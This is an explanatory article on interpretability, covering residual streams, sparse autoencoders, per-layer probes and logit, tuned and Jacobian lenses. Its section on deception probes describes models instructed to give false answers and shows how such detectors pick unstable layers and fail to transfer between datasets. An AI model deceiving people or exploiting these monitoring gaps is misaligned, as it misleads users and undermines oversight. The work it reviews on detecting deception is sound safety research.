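# How a neural network's features change from layer to layer

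## Layers, the residual stream and features

A deep neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. Its features are the properties of the input, or of the upcoming output, that its internal activations represent, and they differ from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, survey the features at every layer to infer what each part of the network does. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have not settled whether early, middle and late layers have distinct roles, or how well measurements of individual layers can describe a computation that runs through all of them.

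### From tokens to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in that vocabulary, it outputs the probability that the token comes next. The model first looks up each input token in an embedding table and gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its length ranges from some hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. The model then keeps one vector at every position in the sequence, and each layer changes those vectors by adding to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing itself.

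A layer, or block, has two sublayers. The first is attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the position it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and passes these scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values using those weights and writes the result into the residual stream. The second sublayer is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. It projects the vector into a wider hidden layer, typically with four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back to the original width.

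Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole layer as follows, with $h_l$ for the state that layer $l$ receives:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a sublayer reads it. (Some models run the two sublayers in parallel, so that the MLP reads $h_l$ without $a_l$, but the last line stays the same.) A layer's contribution is therefore simply $h_{l+1} - h_l$, which anyone who has recorded the states can get by subtraction. Applying the rule over and over gives the final state of a model with $L$ layers:

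$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final state $h_L$ into a score for every token, $W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_L)$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A model with no layers would pass the embedding straight to the unembedding. No information could arrive from other positions, so the best it could do is predict from a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Everything beyond that comes from the terms that the layers add to the residual stream. Each term depends on the state that the earlier terms built up, so removing one usually changes those that come after it, and the sum can't be read as a list of separate jobs, one per layer.

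Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, perhaps because the stream has limited space. They calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and those neurons have to communicate through it with as many neurons above.

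Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers compare them by relative depth, a layer's index divided by the total. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained their widest dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 26-layer model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42-layer one, which are relative depths of roughly 0.2, 0.47 and 0.73 in both. Some evidence supports this convention. When Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallower Qwen model to those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. Exact layer numbers can be ambiguous, because some authors count from 0 and others from 1, and $h_l$ can mean the state before or after layer $l$.

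### Features as directions

Looking for features in single neurons makes some sense inside an MLP's hidden layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But many of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. Looking for features in single coordinates of the residual stream makes much less sense, because no operation there singles out individual coordinates. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

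So researchers usually model a feature as a direction $\phi_i$ in the space of activations. On this view, which goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, a state is approximately a weighted sum of such directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input, and projecting the state onto $\phi_i$ gives an estimate of that strength. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, ask for something more: a feature should also be causally relevant, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes the behaviour that goes with the concept. They regard linearity as a useful approximation. Simple linear classifiers recover many concepts, and adding a single direction to the activations can steer a model's behaviour, but other studies have found representations that spread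 over several interacting subspaces or that depend on nonlinear transformations.

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these extra directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced superposition in a network small enough to inspect. The network compressed five features $x$ into two dimensions, $h = Wx$, and recovered them as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, it represented more than two features, in directions that were not all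 at right angles.

Packing features together makes them interfere with each other. In the plane, five evenly spaced directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A slightly negative $b$ lets the ReLU remove that false signal, and the arrangement works as long as neighbouring features are seldom active together. The hypothesis remains unproven for large language models. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues point out that these can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

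If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, it should be possible to learn the stock from data. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, encodes it as a much longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, and then rebuilds the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

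The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned directions, and $f(x)$ gives the amount of each. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity; in *Gemma Scope* this is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0,$$

where the last term counts the entries of $f(x)$ that are not zero and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. The function $\sigma$ there is a JumpReLU, which leaves a value alone if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned entries latents, to keep them apart from the features that the model itself is supposed to have. The distinction matters, since training rewards a latent for helping to rebuild activations sparsely, and whether it also corresponds to something the model computes with is a separate question.

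*Gemma Scope* contains more than 400 of these dictionaries, covering every layer and sublayer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Their reconstructions are inexact, so replacing the true activation with the reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse. The effect is larger for the residual stream than for the output of one sublayer, probably because the stream carries everything the earlier layers pass on. Each dictionary is also trained separately, so a feature that persists for ten layers may appear as ten latents in ten dictionaries, with nothing in the training to link them. Crosscoders are meant to fix this by learning one dictionary for several layers together.

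### Two senses of "distributed"

People call a network's representations distributed for two largely unrelated reasons. The older one concerns the neurons of a single layer, and *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates it into two ideas, composition and superposition. With composition, a network could have one set of neurons for colours and another for shapes, so that a green square activates "green" and "square" together. With superposition, it could spread each feature over several neurons that also represent other features.

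A third network in the same note has one neuron for every combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or red square, and none for colour alone. A linear classifier trained to detect red will still succeed, by adding up the neurons for the red shapes, but it seems wrong to say this network has a feature for red. Such a classifier can therefore mislead anyone measuring which features a layer has.

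The other sense is about depth. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) observes that two neighbouring layers are almost parallel branches, because every layer adds to the same sum. The one difference is an extra connection that lets the earlier layer influence the later one. A step of computation that would fit in one layer can therefore be split between two, with each writing part of the feature. This would be natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps. A record of a single layer would not reveal the split. Even a record of every layer may be ambiguous, because when a feature grows stronger over two layers, they might have computed it together, or the first might have produced it and the second only amplified it.

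### Presence, production and use

Much confusion about what layers do comes from failing to distinguish whether a feature is present at a layer, produced by it, or used by it. A feature is present at a layer if one can find it in the residual stream there. A layer produces the feature if it writes the feature to the stream, and uses the feature if it reads it and would write something different without it.

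An imaginary network with three layers shows how features can change from layer to layer. Its state has three coordinates, one each for features A, B and C, and starts at (1, 0, 0). Layer 1 adds 2 to B. Layer 2 adds nothing. Layer 3 reads the value of B, sets B to 0, and writes half of that value to C.

| Step | Added | State afterwards (A, B, C) | B present afterwards | Layer produces B | Layer uses B |
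|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1, 0, 0) | no | – | – |
| Layer 1 | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| Layer 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | yes | no | no |
| Layer 3 | (0, −2, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | no | no | yes |

A classifier trained to detect B would work equally well after layer 1 and after layer 2, even though layer 2 does nothing with B. After layer 3, the classifier would no longer detect B. A researcher who looked only at the final state would conclude that B played no role, although C exists only because of B.

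Removing layers gives different information, but it can also mislead. Without layer 2, the network still ends at (1, 0, 1). Without layer 3, it ends at (1, 2, 0). Without layer 1, there is no B for later layers to read, so layer 3 has nothing to convert and the state stays at (1, 0, 0). If C is the direction that the unembedding turns into the correct token, removing layer 1 does as much damage as removing layer 3, even though only layer 3 writes C.

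In real models, unlike this one, attention lets a layer read the states of earlier positions, so a feature that no layer uses at its own position may matter a great deal several tokens later. Presence is by far the easiest of the three to establish in practice. Barez and colleagues describe the classifier studies that flourished between 2016 and 2019 as a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from presence.

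### The precedent of image networks

The expectation that features grow more abstract with depth came from computer vision. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and found edge detectors in the first layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) described a similar sequence in another classifier, GoogLeNet: edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. According to its appendix, textures grow more complex but stay local up to layer 3b, and then there is a marked jump at layer 4a, which has units for bookshelves and dogs' eyes. Features in an image classifier can keep growing more abstract up to the output because the output is itself a category, such as a breed of dog. A language model takes in tokens and predicts the next one, so however abstract its middle layers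 become, its last state has to pick out one vocabulary entry, in the right language and with the right capitalisation. Often that entry is only the first fragment of a word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a progression of this kind: the state at the first layer encodes little more than the current token, and in the final layers abstract concepts give way to representations tied to the imminent output. In the four-stage hypothesis about language models, which has been tested by removing and swapping layers, the last stages also settle the output.

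## What trained probes can decode at each layer

The simplest way to find out whether a feature is present at a layer is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from that layer's activations. The model stays fixed while the probe trains. Training a probe takes little compute, so researchers usually train one for every layer and compare the scores.

### Training one probe per layer

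Suppose we want to know where in a model the truth of a statement becomes readable. We collect a thousand or two statements labelled true or false, run the model on each, and record the residual stream after every layer. Many studies record it at the last token, because in most current language models only the last position can have received information from every word. For each layer $l$ we then fit a separate logistic regression:

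$$p(\text{true} \mid h_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_l \cdot h_l + b_l)}}$$

The probe essentially projects the state onto the direction $w_l$. Testing each layer's probe on statements held back from training gives a curve of scores across layers. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and a completely reversed ranking scores 0.

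*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the standard reason for keeping the probe linear, which is that a more powerful classifier could succeed by learning complicated boundaries that don't correspond to any direction in the residual stream.

If probe accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the property has become easier for a linear classifier to read. The layer may have computed the property, copied it from another token, or only rearranged information that was already there. A plateau often means only that the residual stream is carrying the feature forward. If accuracy falls, later layers have removed the feature or mixed it with others. Accuracy peaks at the layer where the property is easiest to read, which may not be the layer that computed it.

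In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained probes throughout image classifiers to predict the same categories as the network. In ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks, the probes' error was 0.99 on the raw image, 0.51 after the thirteenth block and 0.31 after the last. The error fell at every block but one, where it rose by 0.01.

Probes can become more accurate at later layers even though a layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer it was computed from. According to Alain and Bengio, this happens because probes measure how conveniently the information is arranged, and the layers of a deep network make that arrangement more convenient. (At a single position in a language model, the information itself can increase, because attention brings it in from other positions.) They also found that accuracy can rise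 without training. In a small classifier of handwritten digits with random weights, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% on the way through the network.

### BERT and the order of linguistic tasks

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to test whether a language model analyses a sentence in a fixed order. BERT, unlike the models behind today's assistants, reads in both directions and learns by filling in masked words. The eight labelling tasks included parts of speech, constituents (phrases), dependencies (which word depends on which), named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only BERT's vectors for the words it had to label, so it could use information about the rest of the sentence only if BERT had encoded it in those vectors.

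They measured depth in two ways. In one, the probe read a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights along with the task. A layer with a large weight was one the probe found useful, and averaging the layer numbers by weight gave a centre of gravity. In the other, they trained a series of cumulative probes, which had access to layer 0 (the embeddings), then to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain at layer $l$ is the improvement when that layer joins the earlier ones:

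$$\text{gain}(l) = \text{score}(l) - \text{score}(l-1)$$

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \cdot \text{gain}(l)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{gain}(l)}$$

If a four-layer model has cumulative scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85 at layers 0 to 4, the gains at layers 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0. The expected layer is (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0) / 0.35 = 0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.86. The formula ignores the score of 0.50 that the embeddings provide and the 0.15 that no layer provides. Because it is an average, it also gives the same expected layer for a task that the model solves entirely at layer 2 and one that it solves half at layer 1 and half at layer 3.

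In the 24-layer version of BERT, part-of-speech information came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Conventional language-processing software works in much the same order, hence the "pipeline" in the title of Tenney and colleagues' paper. The weights that the probes learned for each layer were concentrated on a few layers for syntactic tasks, but were close to uniform for some semantic tasks. Most of the gains in probe performance came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the learned weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this difference to easy examples, which a probe can guess from shallow statistics many layers before BERT resolves the hard ones.

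The pipeline order in the original study was an average over many sentences, and individual sentences often departed from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic role had become clear. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but the layer weights had several peaks and valleys. It advises against relying on the output of a single best layer.

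Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) raised a more serious challenge in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They reproduced the measurements but disputed what they mean. Some tasks involve longer spans than others, and for several tasks the expected layer is higher for longer examples. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities whenever the examples were of similar length. The order reversed when all the dependencies spanned nine or more tokens and all the entities spanned three to five.

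By varying the mix of context lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on context length and not only on BERT, although seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so context length can't produce just any order. Tenney and colleagues' ranking describes BERT well on their datasets, but it is weak evidence that BERT performs syntax first because it is syntax.

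### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe trained on enough examples may succeed by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

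They tested it on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on real parts of speech, at 97.3%, but it also reached 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

The control also changed which layer looked best. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to read word identity, which is enough to guess most parts of speech. A small difference in probe accuracy between two layers may therefore reflect nothing about the property being probed.

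Control tasks have critics too, though none of those cited here thinks raw accuracy is enough. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because a word like "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task. By that measure it would be the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, so a probe that relies on memorisation scores worse.

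In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's lexeme ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense). In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and did worse with depth. Accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 throughout, so it doesn't tie inflection to any particular layer. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on random ones, was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the lexeme. The lexeme figure is low partly because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, just as it determines the random label. Li and Subramani add that there are far more lexemes than inflections, which may explain some of the decline in lexeme accuracy.

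In the same study, lexeme accuracy in the middle layers was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream and 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention heads' outputs. Much of what a probe finds in the stream at a middle layer is probably carried over from earlier layers.

A probe's controls need to fit its task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a state from a written-out chain of reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control removes this advantage by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen.

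### Truth

Truth is harder to decode than grammar because a statement's wording doesn't determine whether it is true. *Truth is universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reported a classifier that detected lies from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the classifier's accuracy as 94% and infers that the model determines a statement's truth in its early to middle layers.

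In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which also has 32 layers. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But when the probes from layers 4 to 10 were applied to negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was close to 0, because they classified true sentences as false and false ones as true. We would expect this if the early layers represent that a city and a country belong together but haven't yet combined that with the "not".

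They then measured how much of the variation between true and false statements lay along a direction that flips under negation, and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.10. At layer 12 they were equal, at about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 the direction unaffected by negation had the larger share. So Bürger and colleagues had picked a layer in the middle of this transition, and a near-perfect score at layer 4 would have been even more misleading.

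The depth also depended on how hard the statement was to check. Simple facts became readable in the early to middle layers, but sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" became readable much later. At layer 12, the AUROC for one-step sums was still only about 0.65. Claims about how many of five listed cities are in a given country also became readable late, and their AUROC peaked at around 0.82. With two cities, the curve resembled the one for simple facts, probably because the model can check each city without counting, but the AUROC dropped as soon as there were three. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the difference, much as it did in BERT.

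Other studies of similar-sized models mostly find that probes decode truth best at middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports a mid-layer peak in all its models and datasets, and its linear probes did better than its nonlinear ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found nearly identical curves for linear and nonlinear probes in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on four datasets. These results support treating the signal as roughly linear, but they don't show that probes at different layers decode the same thing.

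### Deception and the moving peak

Deception probes try to detect whether a model is saying something false on purpose, or at least on instruction. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek, write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. Peak accuracy stayed below 70% in models under 3 billion parameters, and reached about 80% in the ordinary 7B and 14B models and 90% in the 7B reasoning model.

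On other data, the signal appears much earlier. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, and chose layer 12, a relative depth of 0.375. It compares this with a deception probe by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, at layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, a relative depth of 0.275. The ten layers scored almost the same, so the choice of layer 12 is not very informative.

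*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) measured how uncertain such peaks are. Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, using factual questions with system prompts that asked for honest or false answers. To find the best layer, he searched all but the first 30% of the network. For the last two columns, he resampled the data many times and searched all the layers.

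| Model | Layers | Best layer | AUROC there | Peak after resampling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 8 | 0.999 | 13 | 7–25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 33 | 0.998 | 6 | 1–32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 23 | 0.999 | 31 | 18–47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 27 | 1.000 | 26 | 9–61 |

The intervals cover most of each network, so they are compatible with almost any rule, including Boxo and colleagues' two-thirds rule. When many layers score close to 1, small chance variations in sampling determine which layer scores highest.

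It's also doubtful that these probes detect deception as such. Between 29% and 41% of the examples that Kumar labelled deceptive contained a correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed, and the probes scored just as well on these. They may be detecting an intention to deceive, or just an instruction to lie in the system prompt. They also didn't transfer reliably between datasets. The 27B probe trained on simple factual lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on a dataset where models contradict their own beliefs, far worse than guessing. Each dataset has its own best layer, but in the two larger models, retraining the probe at the other dataset's best layer didn't help on average, because the direction that separates deceptive from honest examples also differed between datasets.

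### Decodable and used

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present at that layer. In the main comparisons of *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), once a probe could recover the truth perfectly at some layer, it could do so at every later layer measured. But the prompt stated the relevant fact, so the probe may only have been reading a copy of the input that the model had kept.

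Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses the information a probe decodes. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes that information and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. They found that removing information a probe decodes accurately doesn't always have a large effect.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the same idea to a truth probe at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B Instruct. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) had found that accuracy peaked at layer 21 in this model and around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The model was instructed to answer wrongly when judging whether statements were true or false. Tiwari and colleagues ranked a sparse autoencoder's latents in two ways: by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's,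 and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to that latent. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The contrast was smaller when the latents were ranked on one half of the data and tested on the other, with 12.2% flipped for latents high on both lists, 8.5% for those high only for the probe, and 1% for random ones. So the probe's direction was a poor guide to which latents mattered most, but what it read was still somewhat relevant to the answer.

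## What each layer's state says in words

A probe tests for one property, which researchers must choose in advance and label in the data. A lens needs no labels and turns a layer's state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers then look at the highest-scoring tokens. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in what they do to the state before applying the model's own unembedding.

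### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats the state at an intermediate layer as though it were the final state:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_l)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. It is only informative if the intermediate state already uses the coordinates the unembedding reads. That is plausible near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the state, but less so in earlier layers.

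The imaginary three-layer network with features A, B and C shows how the assumption can fail. After layer 1 its state is (1, 2, 0), and B already holds everything layer 3 needs to produce the correct token. But if the unembedding scores that token by coordinate C, the logit lens gives it a score of 0, and the answer would seem to appear suddenly at layer 3.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, gives an example from the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model has to identify the spider before it can supply the number of legs. In the lower layers examined, starting at layer 15, the logit lens returned continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The model may have identified the spider at around layer 26, or it may have done so earlier, in coordinates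 that the logit lens does not read.

The logit lens still shaped how researchers think about depth. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues applied it to multilingual prompts and found that models pass through an English-like representation before they produce a word in the target language. They proposed an input phase, a concept phase and an output phase, with the English-like states in the concept phase. But a lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, so a concept that belonged to no language would appear as the token with the closest direction. In a model trained mostly on English, that would often be an English word.

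### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the problem of coordinates with the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ can rotate and stretch the state into the output's coordinates. The bias vector $b_l$ adds the same amount for every input. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the imaginary network, a tuned lens for the state after layer 1 could learn to move half of B into C and would then score the correct token properly.

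Training can also give a tuned lens information that the state doesn't contain. Suppose layer 1 adds 2 to B on every input. The network then always ends with C at 1, so a tuned lens for the starting state can learn a bias that puts 1 in C. It will predict the correct token before any layer has run.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a similar pattern. In the first third of the network, $A_l$ was almost the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. When they removed the bias, the tuned lens's predictions became nearly the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage at these depths therefore came from the bias, which is the same for every input.

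Deeper in the network, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer rather than the steps leading to it. On a question with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", it ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards. "Mars" appeared at some layers but ranked lower. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, then returns the most likely token of that kind. A lens can therefore predict the output very well from an early layer and still be a poor guide to what the model is computing there.

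### Common tokens in the early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models predicted the next token of Wikipedia passages. At Pythia's first layer, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common in English Wikipedia more than 75% of the time, but those ten tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these first-layer choices had changed by the final layer. When the first layer's top choice was a rare token, it changed nearly every time.

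Gupta and colleagues call the pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that attention has had little chance to gather context in the early layers, and that without context the best strategy is to guess a common token. But the same argument applies to the lens, which is trained to match the final prediction. If a state contains little information about that prediction, the lens does best by learning a bias towards common tokens. A list with "the" at the top might then reflect the lens's training more than the layer.

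The bias can't explain everything, however. About a fifth of the common-token choices at Pythia's first layer match the final prediction. A lens that always ranked the same token first would match only as often as the model finally predicts that token. One token is unlikely to account for a fifth of final predictions, since the ten most common together account for a third. The lens is probably using something from the state, though this might be only the identity of the current token. Gupta and colleagues also ran ablations on the tuned lens, which they take as confirmation that the results reflect information in the early layers. Even so, finding common tokens at the top of the list doesn't show that later layers use them as guesses to refine.

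The evidence is better for a change around the middle of the network. When the models answered multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rose to the top of the tuned lens's list within roughly the first half of the layers, and the later layers settled which letter to output. To test this without the lens, Gupta and colleagues ran the model on a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and saved the state at the last position. They then used it to replace the state at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they did this at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after this change. So by that depth, the state at the last position already determines which set of answers the model will choose from.

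The tuned lens ranked the model's eventual output token highly at earlier layers for function words and punctuation than for nouns and verbs. In answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached a high rank at a much later layer than the others. This is unsurprising, since "New" and "York" are already part of the input when the model has to produce "City".

### The Jacobian lens

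Gurnee and colleagues wanted to correct for the change of coordinates without training a lens to predict the output. Their Jacobian lens derives its correction from the model's later layers.

Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the state at layer $l$ and position $t$. The later layers carry the change forward, and attention can spread it to other positions, so the final state may change at position $t$ and at every position $t'$ after it. If $\delta$ is small, the change is approximately linear:

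$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final state changes as we change coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. Multiplying the Jacobian by $\delta$, and the result by $W_U$, gives the approximate effect on every token's score, if we ignore the normalisation.

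A Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes what a direction generally does with what the model happens to do with it in that prompt. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over starting positions, over the same and all later target positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_l = \Big\langle \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}} \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for this average, which gives one square matrix per layer. To read a state, they multiply it by that matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

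$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l))$$

The highest-ranked tokens are those that the state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens followed by a softmax.

In the imaginary network, the later layers leave A alone, set B to 0 and add half of B to C. The Jacobian lens after layer 1 is therefore

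$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac{1}{2} & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the correct token gets a score of 1, where the logit lens gave it 0. Applied to the starting state, (1, 0, 0), the Jacobian lens gives the correct token 0, because a Jacobian leaves out the constant 2 that layer 1 is about to add. This avoids the tuned lens's mistake, but it also makes the Jacobian lens bad at predicting the output. In Sonnet 4.5 it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network.

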